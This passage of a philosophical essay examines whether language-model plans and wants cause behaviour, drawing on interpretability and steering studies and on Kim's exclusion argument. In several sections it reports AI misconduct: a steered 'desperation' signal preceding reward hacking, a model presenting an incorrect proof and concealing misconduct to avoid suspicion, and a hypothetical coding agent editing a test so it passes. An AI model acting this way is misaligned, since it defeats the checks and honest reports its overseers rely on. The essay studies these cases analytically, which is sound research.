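The imitation is imperfect, so the tracing yields only a hypothesis about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the real model at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. When they also added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, it tended to end the line with "green". The same change at any other token had no effect. They then injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model injected with "green" wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

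The earlier words in the line changed as well. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison. With those features suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit". If the suppression had affected only the choice of the last word, the line would have started as before and then ended awkwardly.

By the standard applied to the coding agent, the claim "the model planned to end on 'rabbit'" has causal content. It implied what would happen if researchers changed the model's inner state, which nobody could have worked out from its couplets alone, however many they read.

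Whether the planned word made a difference depends on which effect we ask about. It caused the line to end in "rabbit", but suppressing it didn't stop the line from rhyming, because the model had "habit" as a backup.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Perhaps their second network lacked features for the other words, or perhaps the model doesn't always plan. Across all the kinds of task they studied, their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

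### Twenty-three models

Few other researchers could repeat this work, since Anthropic keeps the model's weights private and the second network is expensive to train. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tried a much simpler method on 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Their method, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a network's activations.

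They sorted first lines of couplets into ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in *-ight* words. To move a model from one family to another, they computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for the new family − average activations for the old family)

with 85 lines in each average. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and in a single layer, one of the successive stages of the network's computation. For each model and pair of families, they kept the token and layer where steering worked best.

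For example, Google's Gemma2 9B followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with a line ending "enduring every trick". When steered towards *-ain*, it tended to end the line with "enduring sun and rain". In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. The clearest exceptions were two small models that rhymed badly even without steering.

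Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the line. If the model had written towards the rhyme, it should still tend to produce it without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance, at roughly the same rate for steered and unsteered lines. The test on unsteered lines is purely behavioural, and it is evidence that models prepare for the rhyme before they reach the last word.

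Their other task was answering questions, using pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", one of which takes "an" and the other "a". Steering a model that was about to answer "an elephant" towards "whale" made it write "a" more often, although the article comes before the noun. This happened in all 23 models. The nouns themselves were harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other much less often than a question about the other would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions, such as which large mammal is endangered.

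In a smaller test, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and steered it from "are 3" towards "is 1". To check whether steering changed only the verb, which then changed the number, they typed "is" into the prompt in a separate run, and the model never answered "1". Steering on the keys question gave "1" in 58% of cases, so it must have affected the number by some route other than the verb. But steering worked unusually well on this question. Over all the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "1" only 9% of the time.

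Maar and colleagues compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. The instruction-tuned versions rhymed better and generally scored higher on the measures of planning in poetry. They also responded more strongly to steering with neutral questions, but there was no clear pattern with strongly suggestive ones. Maar and colleagues suggest that the further training may boost planning. But it may simply make models more reliable at producing the requested couplet, since all the planning measures rose and fell with how well a model rhymed.

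### A choice or a glance back?

All 23 models responded to steering at the last word of the first line. This doesn't show that they had already chosen a rhyme, because the steering may only change the information the model retrieves from that word when it later produces the rhyme. If a poet's first line ends in "brick", changing that word to "pain" would change her next ending whether she had already decided on "trick" or only looked back at the line when she needed a rhyme. Maar and colleagues count as planning any representation that encodes a property of a later word and helps to produce it, so their definition covers both cases.

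Steering at the line break is more informative, because a line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme that the model stores there comes from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only for Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this in 14 models from three families. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest models of all three families, these activations carried considerable information about the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then ran each model on two versions of a first line with different last words, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear".

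Copying all the activations at the line break switched the rhyme in 67% of attempts with Gemma-3-27B and in 0 to 7% with the other 13 models. Most of those 13 took the rhyme from the last word, though some also had information about the rhyme at the line break. In these models, that information was like a barometer's reading, because a probe could use it to predict the rhyme but changing it had almost no effect on the rhyme.

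In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Transferring only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of attempts, while replacing everything in a single layer switched it in at most 63%.

Gemma3 27B also has a backup for planning its rhymes. The model still planned and rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from reading the line break, and also when they blocked only the last word. It failed when they blocked both.

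*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes both that word and the earlier words that allow it to fit. By this standard, some models plan to write "accountant" and therefore write "an" instead of "a" before it. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

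The same study found that steering a model towards a word could elicit some planning, and that larger models planned more under steering. This complicates the other results, because a model may be able to write towards a word that a researcher has introduced without ever choosing one in advance itself. The account in terms of interventions is based on what would happen if someone changed a state. To say that a plan caused a particular line, a researcher also has to show that the plan was there before the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues showed this for "rabbit" by finding the features first and then suppressing them.

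### When "plan" is the right description

The same event can be described as a researcher setting certain activations or as her changing the model's planned word. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain when the second, more abstract description is justified.

They treat both the network and the simpler story about it as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and an intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. Let L be the detailed model, such as a network, and H the simple one, such as a short program. H is an abstraction of L if there is a translation τ from states of L to states of H, and a translation ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, such that

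τ(Run(L*ᵢ*)) = Run(H*_ω(i)*)

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. Run(L*ᵢ*) is the state L ends up in after intervention *i*. So if we change the network, let it run and translate the result, we must get the same answer as if we had made the corresponding change to the program and run that.

One of their examples is a program with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two inputs match (B₁) and whether the last two match (B₂), and outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same. A small neural network does the same job, but nothing in it is labelled B₁. For the first two inputs, it computes two numbers: how far the first exceeds the second, and how far the second exceeds the first, with 0 in place of any negative amount. These numbers are equal exactly when the two inputs match.

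Given 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the program outputs "no". The network's two numbers are 1 and 0. Suppose a researcher replaces them with 0 and 0, the numbers the network would compute if the first two inputs were 1 and 1. In the program, this corresponds to changing B₁ to "match", which changes the output to "yes". If the network's output changes in the same way, here and after every other such replacement, she can say that these two numbers are the network's version of B₁.

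A story about planning can take the same form, as a program that picks a last word W that rhymes and makes sense, writes words that lead up to W, and then writes W. To say that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, researchers need to find activations they can treat as W. Changing those activations from "rabbit" to "green" must have the same effects as changing W in the program, both on the last word and on the words before it. The experiments by Lindsey and colleagues come fairly close to meeting this condition. But the program would end on the injected word every time, while the model did so in 70% of cases, so the program is at best an approximate abstraction of the model.

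None of this requires the plan to be anything more than the activations. If it is nothing more, the exclusion argument bears on whether the plan causes anything in its own right.

Geiger and colleagues warn that researchers who may use any translation they like will find too many representations. With a complicated enough translation, someone could find a plan to end on "rabbit" in almost any network. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by fixing a tight formula for their models' degrees of belief. The translation in the poetry case is simple, since a few features stand for each word, and the researchers labelled those features before they measured the effect of changing them.

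### What steering can get wrong

Philosophers call a manipulation fat-handed if it changes other causes of the effect along with the intended one. Steering can easily be fat-handed. The average difference between lines ending in *-ick* words and lines ending in *-ain* words includes the difference in sound, but it could also include a difference in mood if lines ending in "pain" are sadder. Maar and colleagues replaced some sets of lines in which many ended in the same word, and found that balanced sets made better vectors. They also steered with the difference between two features that respond to *-eep* and *-ight* words. In one test with Gemma2 9B, this produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. It is unlikely that two such different methods both succeeded by accidentally changing the mood.

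Another worry is that the change to the network may be too strong. In the example with four inputs, the researcher put in numbers that the network computes for some input, and Ma and Rui did the same when they copied activations from one run to another. But Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, and Maar and colleagues added one and a half times the average difference. Either change may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works.

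Maar and colleagues do not report steering the model in a random direction, which is the usual way to check whether any push of the same size would have had the same effect as their rhyme vectors. This omission matters less for their main result than for their measures of how much steering alters the model's predictions along the way. A random push could easily spoil a rhyme, but it would hardly make a model end line after line with words that rhyme with "night". Almost any push, however, would alter the model's predictions somewhat.

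Ma and Rui did run controls, but they used copied activations and intervened at the last word. When they replaced the activations with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the models almost never produced the new rhyme. Copying activations from the correct line produced it in up to 96% of attempts with Gemma-3-27B and 90% with Qwen3-32B.

As a different kind of control, Lindsey and colleagues made the same change at other tokens. Part of this comparison is less informative, because the "rabbit" features were active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere was bound to do little. But they also added "green" at the other tokens, which could have had an effect and didn't.

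The labels given to features are the hardest thing to check. Lindsey and colleagues list the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare" among their successful "rabbit" injections. A feature that can lead to "hare" may represent something broader than the word "rabbit", perhaps small animals with long ears. Injecting it might then make the model write about such animals without planning to end on any word. That would not explain why the animal came at the end of the line so often, or why "green" did. But the example shows that a researcher can be right that a state influences the ending and only roughly right about what the state represents.

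The evidence for plans about particular words is also much weaker in smaller models. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. This changed the chance of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhymes. These models may select a rhyming sound in advance and the word itself only later.

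### Does the evidence need more behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside models is too fragile a way to find beliefs, desires or intentions. The usual procedure is to list what an intention does, find an inner state that does those things, and conclude that this state is an intention. They object that very different mental states may pass the same tests, and that we can tell them apart only by observing a system's behaviour across many kinds of situation.

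One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it, where accepting means treating it as true for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, without believing it. Either state would guide what she says in court. We would learn which it was from what she says to a friend, or what she does when something different is at stake. A probe that detects whether a model represents a sentence as true can't draw this distinction.

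The philosopher Iwan Williams asked whether the words a model plans in the rhyme experiments are intentions. He used Michael Bratman's list of features, on which an intention aims to make the world fit its content, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, commits the agent, and fits into a system of plans. Williams thought that planned words have the first three features to some degree but doubted that they commit the model. While it writes towards "hat", a rival such as "cat" goes on influencing the line, whereas someone who had made up his mind would have dropped the rival.

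Friedman and Duede reply that people who have made up their minds often keep a backup plan. A traveller who intends to take the last train may book a hotel room that she can cancel, in case she misses it. A continuing influence from "cat" might be such a fallback or a sign that the model never decided, and we can't tell which from experiments on one state in isolation.

They are right, and their remedy suits this question. A user could stop the model halfway through the line and forbid the word "hat". If the model had been keeping "cat" available, the words already written should allow a smooth change to it. Repeating this with other poems, instructions and interruptions would show whether the pattern is stable.

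They generally recommend studying models mainly by varying the conversation, the instructions, the available tools and the accumulated text. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather rather than watching birds fly and then asking what feathers contribute. They don't oppose looking inside models, but they don't think it is the largest part of understanding them.

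However, behaviour alone can leave the causal question open, because improvisation and planning can lead to the same couplet. Researchers who knew the model well guessed wrong about which it was doing. Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B don't, although all three write rhyming couplets. Varying the conversation might eventually reveal some difference between the models, but researchers had to intervene at the line break to show which activations affected the rhyme.

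The barometer problem applies equally to behaviour, since a feature of a model's answers can predict an outcome without causing it. Friedman and Duede recommend looking at how story-like an answer is, because answers with invented facts tend to read more like stories. That may be an excellent warning sign for users, but making an answer less story-like wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

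Their objection therefore applies to the word "intention" and much less to the claim that an inner state shaped the line. The experiments support that claim for Claude 3.5 Haiku and, in a weaker form, for a few Gemma models. We would need to know much more about what the model does with the state before calling it an intention.

### A planned word and a willed outcome

A planned word has some of the properties people expect a want to have. It represents something that hasn't happened yet, it influences the steps that lead to it, and changing it changes both the steps and the result. The woman's want to greet her friend has the same properties, and few people would ask for more before agreeing that it caused her arm to rise.

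But the plan lasts for one line, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the model would keep to it if something interfered. After Lindsey and colleagues injected "green", the model usually wrote a line ending in "green", even when this broke the rhyme the prompt had asked for. A poet about to end a line on "green" after "light" would probably notice and choose another word. The model treated the injected word much as it treated words it had chosen itself, so the state looks more like a stored value that the rest of the computation uses than like something the model is trying to bring about.

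The rhyme itself is a better candidate for an outcome the model wants. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model rhymed with "habit" instead, as an agent that wants to pass a test might find another route when someone locks the test file. But both words were already active at the line break, so the model may only have fallen back on the other one. It would be stronger evidence of wanting if the model found a rhyme it had not already prepared, or kept to its rhyme when the subject of the poem changed.

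The want that the colleague attributes to the coding agent would have to do much more than a planned word does. It would have to last through many commands, even if one of them failed, and guide actions as different as reading a file and rewriting a function. A researcher who found such a state would also have to show that replacing only that state made the agent work towards a different result.

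## Steered motives in language models: does the wanting do anything the activations do not?

Unlike a planned rhyme, which shapes only one line of verse, a want should affect many different choices, and changing the want should change those choices. Researchers have looked for such states by asking models what they prefer, and by adding to or subtracting from the activations that seem to carry a preference or a mood.

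### Preferences that fit a formula

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as indifferent.

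They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Since a model's answers vary, they let each utility vary too, along a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

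This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and their preferences were less often circular. A model choosing at random would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x (or the reverse) in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Simple probes could predict the utilities from the activations, again more accurately in larger models. Some of the preferences were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

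A price list also ranks items without cycles, and it doesn't want anything. To show that the utilities guide behaviour, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still answering a question about preferences, and the model doesn't have to do anything to save it.

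Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences motivate them by offering outcomes the models had ranked highly in return for good work on realistic tasks. They conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are no evidence that those preferences have incentive value for the models or affect what they do elsewhere. A coherent utility function is therefore not enough to show that a model has a motive. The models may still want the outcomes, since they may not believe that anyone will deliver them, or may already be doing their best.

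There is also some doubt about how far the preferences carry from one setting to another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes how models' answers to questionnaires written for people shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answers. Researchers turned to forced choices partly to escape this. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test the forced choices by systematically varying their details, because it is hard to trust someone whose conduct under one set of reasons doesn't help you predict their conduct under another. Likewise, saying that the coding agent wants a pass is of little use if the want vanishes when somebody rewords the task.

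### Pushing on a preference

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave Google's Gemma a choice between two tasks. They added a "preference vector" to the model's activations at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. When the vector was strong, Gemma chose the favoured task in about 99% of the cases where it answered. When they swapped the addition and subtraction, it chose the same task in about 1%.

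The researchers picked the layer to steer using 50 pairs of tasks and measured the effect on 150 others, balanced for how harmful the tasks were. Two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 included a task from the first set, but this overlap could hardly explain a swing from 1% to 99%. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other benign.

This vector is a much better candidate for a motive than a planned word, because it influenced choices between many different tasks. But if it acts as a motive, strengthening it should make Gemma more likely to choose the steered task. When both tasks were benign and the researchers steered only one of them, subtracting the vector controlled the choice completely at high enough strengths, but adding it gave only a small boost. Perhaps Gemma's motivation to do most benign tasks was already strong and had little room to increase.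 Or perhaps subtracting the vector garbled the task description, so that Gemma avoided the task for reasons unrelated to preference. Asking the steered model to describe the task it turned down would help distinguish these explanations.

Choosing a task is also different from caring how it turns out. The obvious next experiment after Zhou and Ackerman's result is to test whether a steered model works longer or more carefully on the task it was steered to choose.

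### Desperation, or a situation with no way out?

Anthropic's researchers have steered states that look even more like motives. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, describes how Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, then used the stories to find a direction in the model's activations for each one. Steering the model towards "desperation" made it more likely to reward hack, which means getting a good score by a shortcut that the people who set the task didn't intend. Steering it away from "calm" had the same effect.

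Anthropic then applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April 2026. The desperation signal rose when the model kept failing at a task and fell once it found a solution, even if that solution was a cheat. In one episode, the model was given a proof that nobody could complete. The signal rose during honest attempts, fell when the model settled on a trick (setting the free variables to zero), and jumped briefly when the model doubted that the trick would work. Signals for hope and satisfaction then replaced it while the model presented an incorrect proof.

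Peiris suggests an alternative to the explanation that desperation drove the model to cheat. The model may represent the kind of situation it is in, such as that of an agent running out of options, and continue in a way that suits it. People use desperate language when they describe hopeless situations, so a direction taken from stories about desperation will pick up part of that representation. On this view, the situation produces both the signal and the cheating, as low air pressure produces both a low barometer reading and a storm, and the signal falls when a path appears because the situation has changed.

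Peiris points to a tension in Anthropic's results. Desperation, a negative emotion, came before cheating, but in other experiments negative emotions made destructive actions rarer and positive emotions made them more common. Vectors for the emotion "paranoia" and the personality trait "perfectionist" had similar effects, as if both simply put the model into a situation that calls for care. The tension is perhaps less serious than it looks, because people's emotions also differ in their effects, with fear making them cautious and desperation making them reckless.

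Peiris also argues that if desperation were the real cause, adding it should produce visibly desperate text. Adding it made the model cheat more while sounding composed, whereas subtracting "calm" made it cheat more and announce it in capital letters. This is weak evidence, since people can be desperate and composed. The steering also changed how often the model cheated, so the vector isn't merely an indicator, as a barometer's needle is of a storm. (Peiris later writes that desperation steering didn't change the behaviour, which contradicts the earlier account.) A better version of the objection is that the steering was fat-handed. It may also have shifted the model's representation of its situation, and that shift may have caused the extra cheating.

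Anthropic could test whether emotion signals drive Mythos Preview's misconduct. In some episodes the model hid its own misconduct, for instance by widening a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious, and features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion signals in those episodes. If they stay flat, something else drives the concealment. She also proposes checking whether the features linked to cheating become active before the desperation signal rises, which would suggest that desperation accompanies the cheating without causing it.

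### Knowing what is wanted and acting on it

A model can represent a goal without acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied how models respond when people share something they have made. Each of 120 messages had a partner with the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The sentence before the ending showed whether the sender was proud and hoping for recognition or wanted blunt criticism.

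In a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a probe told the two intentions apart every time from the activations just before the reply. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on an eighth, so it couldn't rely on familiar words, and a classifier based only on which words appeared did no better than chance. Yet when senders wanted recognition, only 65% of the model's replies gave it without adding unrequested feedback. Steering raised this to 98%. Three human raters who didn't know which replies came from the steered model found a similar change in a smaller sample, from 71% to 100%.

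At the layer where the probe read the intention best, adding the average difference between the two kinds of message didn't help and often produced more unwanted feedback. Kwon succeeded with a vector taken from a probe's weights at a later layer. The layer where a goal is easiest to read may therefore not be the layer where it affects behaviour. All six models in the main comparison represented the intention equally clearly, but three of them acted on it only 57 to 65% of the time, and the other three 82 to 93%.

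Kwon argues that the vector does more than switch feedback on, since it is almost perpendicular to the direction that tracks offers of feedback. But at the strength that worked, it could also override an explicit request, which looks more like a push towards praise than better attention to the sender.

In these experiments the goal belonged to the sender, and a shop assistant can know what discount a customer wants without wanting to give it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe another case of representation without a sign of desire. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The network evidently tracked the board, but its task was to continue the list, and this gives no reason to think it hoped that either side would win.

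Goldstein and Levinstein point out that nearly every theory of desire requires some disposition to act, as well as or instead of an inner representation. They find that language models' behaviour in games suggests a stable disposition but is not decisive. Steering experiments bear on this less than one might expect, because they show that a model acts differently while someone is manipulating an internal state, and a stable disposition would have to persist without that manipulation.

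Some systems built on language models make it easier to see a goal at work. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses a simulated town called Smallville, where each inhabitant consists of a language model, a written memory and a program that prompts the model to make plans. One inhabitant's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it went round inviting the others and asking what they would like to do there. On Stalnaker's definition, which requires only a disposition to act, it is hard to deny that this agent desired the party. Its desire was a sentence in a file, so we could test whether it caused the invitations by deleting the sentence and seeing whether they stop.

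### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose all these difficulties are resolved. A researcher has found a state of the coding agent that represents the test passing and lasts through many commands, and changing it reliably changes what the agent works towards. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had an argument that even then the want does nothing if it is distinct from its physical basis. He developed it most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). Applied to the woman raising her arm, it runs roughly as follows.

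1. Her want depends on the state of her brain, so it can't change unless her brain changes.
2. Her want is not identical to any state of her brain.
3. If a physical event has a cause at some time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
4. An event can't have two distinct sufficient causes at the same time unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets strike a man's heart at the same instant and either would have killed him.
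5. Wants and brain states don't overdetermine actions in that way.

Her arm's rising has a sufficient cause in her brain (step 3), and her want is distinct from that cause (step 2). Steps 4 and 5 therefore rule out her want as a second sufficient cause of the movement.

Step 1 rules out the reply that the want works independently of the brain. Most scientists assume step 3, which philosophers call the causal closure of the physical, when they look for the causes of a movement in nerves and muscles. Step 3 is even more plausible for a computer, because engineers can trace every output back through the circuits.

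Kim avoided the conclusion that wants do nothing by rejecting step 2 for wants and beliefs. On his view, to want something is to be in whatever state plays a certain role, roughly that of being set off by certain circumstances and leading to certain actions. If a particular brain state plays this role in the woman, then her wanting is that brain state, and it moves her arm. (He thought the argument was much harder to escape for conscious feelings, such as the way pain feels, because he doubted that anyone could define them by their role.) The coding agent's want could be a cause in the same way. The drawback is that quite different activations might play the role in another network, so two agents that both want a pass might share no single state that does the causing.

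Other philosophers reject step 5 and accept that actions have both a mental cause and a physical one. Jerry Fodor would rather accept almost any consequence than give up mental causes. He wrote that if his wanting isn't what makes him reach for something, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world".

### "It's just matrix multiplication"

People often dismiss talk of what a model wants by saying that the model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word. They usually mean that a full account of the computation leaves nothing for a want to explain. This resembles Kim's argument, but Kim's is about causes rather than explanation.

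Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls this the architectural redundancy argument. He replies with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of description. The purpose of a person's sense of temperature is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. Its method is to compare the firing of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerve cells, and its physical form is in the skin, spinal cord and brain. Describing the nerve cells doesn't show that the system has no purpose. Cognitive scientists hope to describe human thought at all of these levels, so if a complete low-level description ruled out wants, it would rule out people's wants as well as the models'.

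This is a good answer to someone who thinks one true description makes another false. It doesn't answer Kim, who could accept that descriptions in terms of wants are true and useful and still ask whether the states they describe cause anything.

If Kim's argument shows that activations deprive wants of causal power, it threatens the activations too. Activations are numbers, and different chips can store the same numbers as different patterns of voltage. If a lower level always deprived the higher one of causal power, the activations would lose theirs to the voltages, and the voltages would lose theirs to the particles. Block objected to Kim that causal power would then drain away to the lowest level of physics, and might drain away without end if there is no lowest level. Whatever preserves the causal power of the activations, whether identity with the voltages or something else, may preserve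 that of the want as well.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set two conditions that a sceptic's explanation must meet before it makes a mental one unnecessary. It must compete with the mental explanation, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be better. "It was trained to predict the next word" fails to compete with "it can reason", because predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may take reasoning. It is also hard to call the training explanation better, since it fits anything a model could write and so predicts nothing in particular.

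Those conditions rule out the slogans, but they don't help much against a specific rival explanation. For example, "its training left it with a habit of editing the test whenever a check fails" competes with "it wants the test to pass" and makes equally definite predictions. The same is true of Peiris's proposal that a model is continuing a familiar kind of situation. Matrix multiplication underlies all of these explanations, and only experiments can decide between them.

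Shevlin, who also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, finds one form of redundancy more threatening. Human writing is full of people saying what they feel and want, so training on it would lead a model to say such things whether or not they were true of it. A model's statement "I want the test to pass" is therefore poor evidence that it wants this. Some of what models say about themselves is plainly false. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a vending machine in its offices, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". But this is a reason to doubt only what models say about themselves, not a want that a researcher has found by changing activations and watching what the agent does.

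Shevlin adds that some mental concepts depend more than others on how a system works inside. People with aphantasia report no mental images, yet they can do tasks that most people do by mentally rotating a picture. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery, because how the task gets done is part of what we mean by "imagery". Belief and desire seem to depend much less on the mechanism. That makes it easier for a machine to have desires, but it also lets the exclusion argument apply, because a want that many mechanisms can realise isn't identical to any one of them.

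### Six hundred ways to have one goal

Stephen Yablo used this fact against the exclusion argument in "Mental Causation" (1992). He imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at anything red. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, containing everything that mattered and nothing more, so the triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet.

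Christian List and Peter Menzies turned this idea into a test in "Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle" (2009). A property makes the difference to an effect if, in cases close to the actual one, the effect would occur whenever the property was present and would not occur if the property was absent.

Suppose the coding agent can enter any of 10,000 activation patterns when it reads that a test has failed, and that 600 of them realise the goal of making the test pass. (A real network has far more of both.) In one run it enters pattern 217, one of the 600, and edits the test.

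If all 600 patterns that realise the goal lead to an edit and none of the other 9,400 do, the goal passes the test, because it makes the difference to whether the agent edits the file. Pattern 217 fails, because without it the agent would probably have entered a similar pattern among the 600 and edited the file anyway. List and Menzies point out that the higher-level cause then excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of the usual exclusion argument.

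Now suppose that only 400 of the 600 patterns lead to an edit, and that pattern 217 has close neighbours that do and close neighbours that don't. The goal no longer makes the difference, since the agent could easily have had it and left the file alone. Pattern 217 doesn't make the difference either, because some of its neighbours also lead to an edit. The difference comes from whatever sets the 400 apart, which might be the goal together with an expectation that nobody will check the file. The exact pattern would make the difference only if none of its neighbours led to an edit.

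The agent's 90 edits in 100 runs could have come about in different ways. Perhaps 540 of the 600 patterns always lead to an edit and the other 60 never do, or perhaps each of the 600 leads to an edit 90% of the time because the agent picks its words partly at random. A researcher could find out which by saving the activations just after the agent reads the error, then restoring them and letting the agent continue 20 times. Each pattern should give either 20 edits or none in the first case, and about 18 in the second. Only in the second case does the goal capture everything about the pattern that affects whether the agent makes the edit.

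Kim answered arguments of this kind by saying that causing something means producing it, and that "the effect wouldn't have happened otherwise" doesn't capture this. Pattern 217 actually set off the commands that changed the file, even if another pattern would have done the same. In their example of boiling water cracking a flask, Jackson and Pettit said only that the temperature explains the crack without producing it. Someone who shares Kim's view of causation will say that List and Menzies have likewise shown that the goal explains the change to the file without producing it, and no number of restored runs will refute this. Someone who thinks that causes are whatever makes the difference has no reason to ask for more than List and Menzies have shown.

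A follower of Kim can also say that "being in one of the 600 patterns" is itself a fact about activations. That seems right, so the goal isn't anything in addition to the activations. How much this concedes to Kim depends on what the 600 patterns have in common. If they all score highly along a single direction, as the preference vector suggests for Gemma's choices between tasks, a researcher can identify them numerically without mentioning wanting. If no short numerical description covers them, and they are alike only in leading the agent towards a pass by whatever route is open, "it wants the test to pass" may be the only manageable way to say which patterns matter.

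### Changing the want and nothing else

Michael Baumgartner argued in "Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-Reductive Physicalism" (2009) that wants cause nothing by Woodward's interventionist definition of causation. Interventionists seem well placed to defend wants as causes, since they ask only whether changing the want would change the action. But a change to a want counts as an intervention only if any effect it has on the action goes through the want. Nobody can change a want without changing the state that realises it, and that state also causes the action by a route that bypasses the want. So no change to a want counts as an intervention.

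Researchers steered Gemma's preference by changing its activations. They could not have changed the preference while keeping the activations as they were.

Woodward replied in "Interventionism and Causal Exclusion" (2015) that Baumgartner had applied the definition to a kind of case it wasn't meant for. Experimenters hold other causes fixed to rule out rivals that could vary separately. Air pressure can change while somebody holds the barometer's needle still, so it makes sense to ask which of them causes the storm. A want can't change while its basis stays the same, just as the temperature of a gas can't change while every molecule keeps its speed. Woodward therefore proposed that a change to the want automatically includes the matching change to its basis, so an experimenter needn't hold the basis fixed.

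Woodward exempts a variable from control only if it can't possibly vary independently of the variable being changed. If Gemma's preference vector also garbled the description of a task, that would be a separate effect, which the researchers would need to rule out. In Peiris's hypothesis, the model's picture of its situation can presumably vary without its desperation varying, so researchers still need to control for that picture.

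In 2013, Baumgartner replied to a draft of Woodward's paper. He objected to the looser definition because, when every change to the want is also a change to its basis, any result that fits "the want caused the edit" fits "the basis caused the edit and the want had no effect" equally well. He seems to be right that experiments can't separate these two hypotheses, but it is less clear that this is a failing of the experiments, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about everything that could happen.

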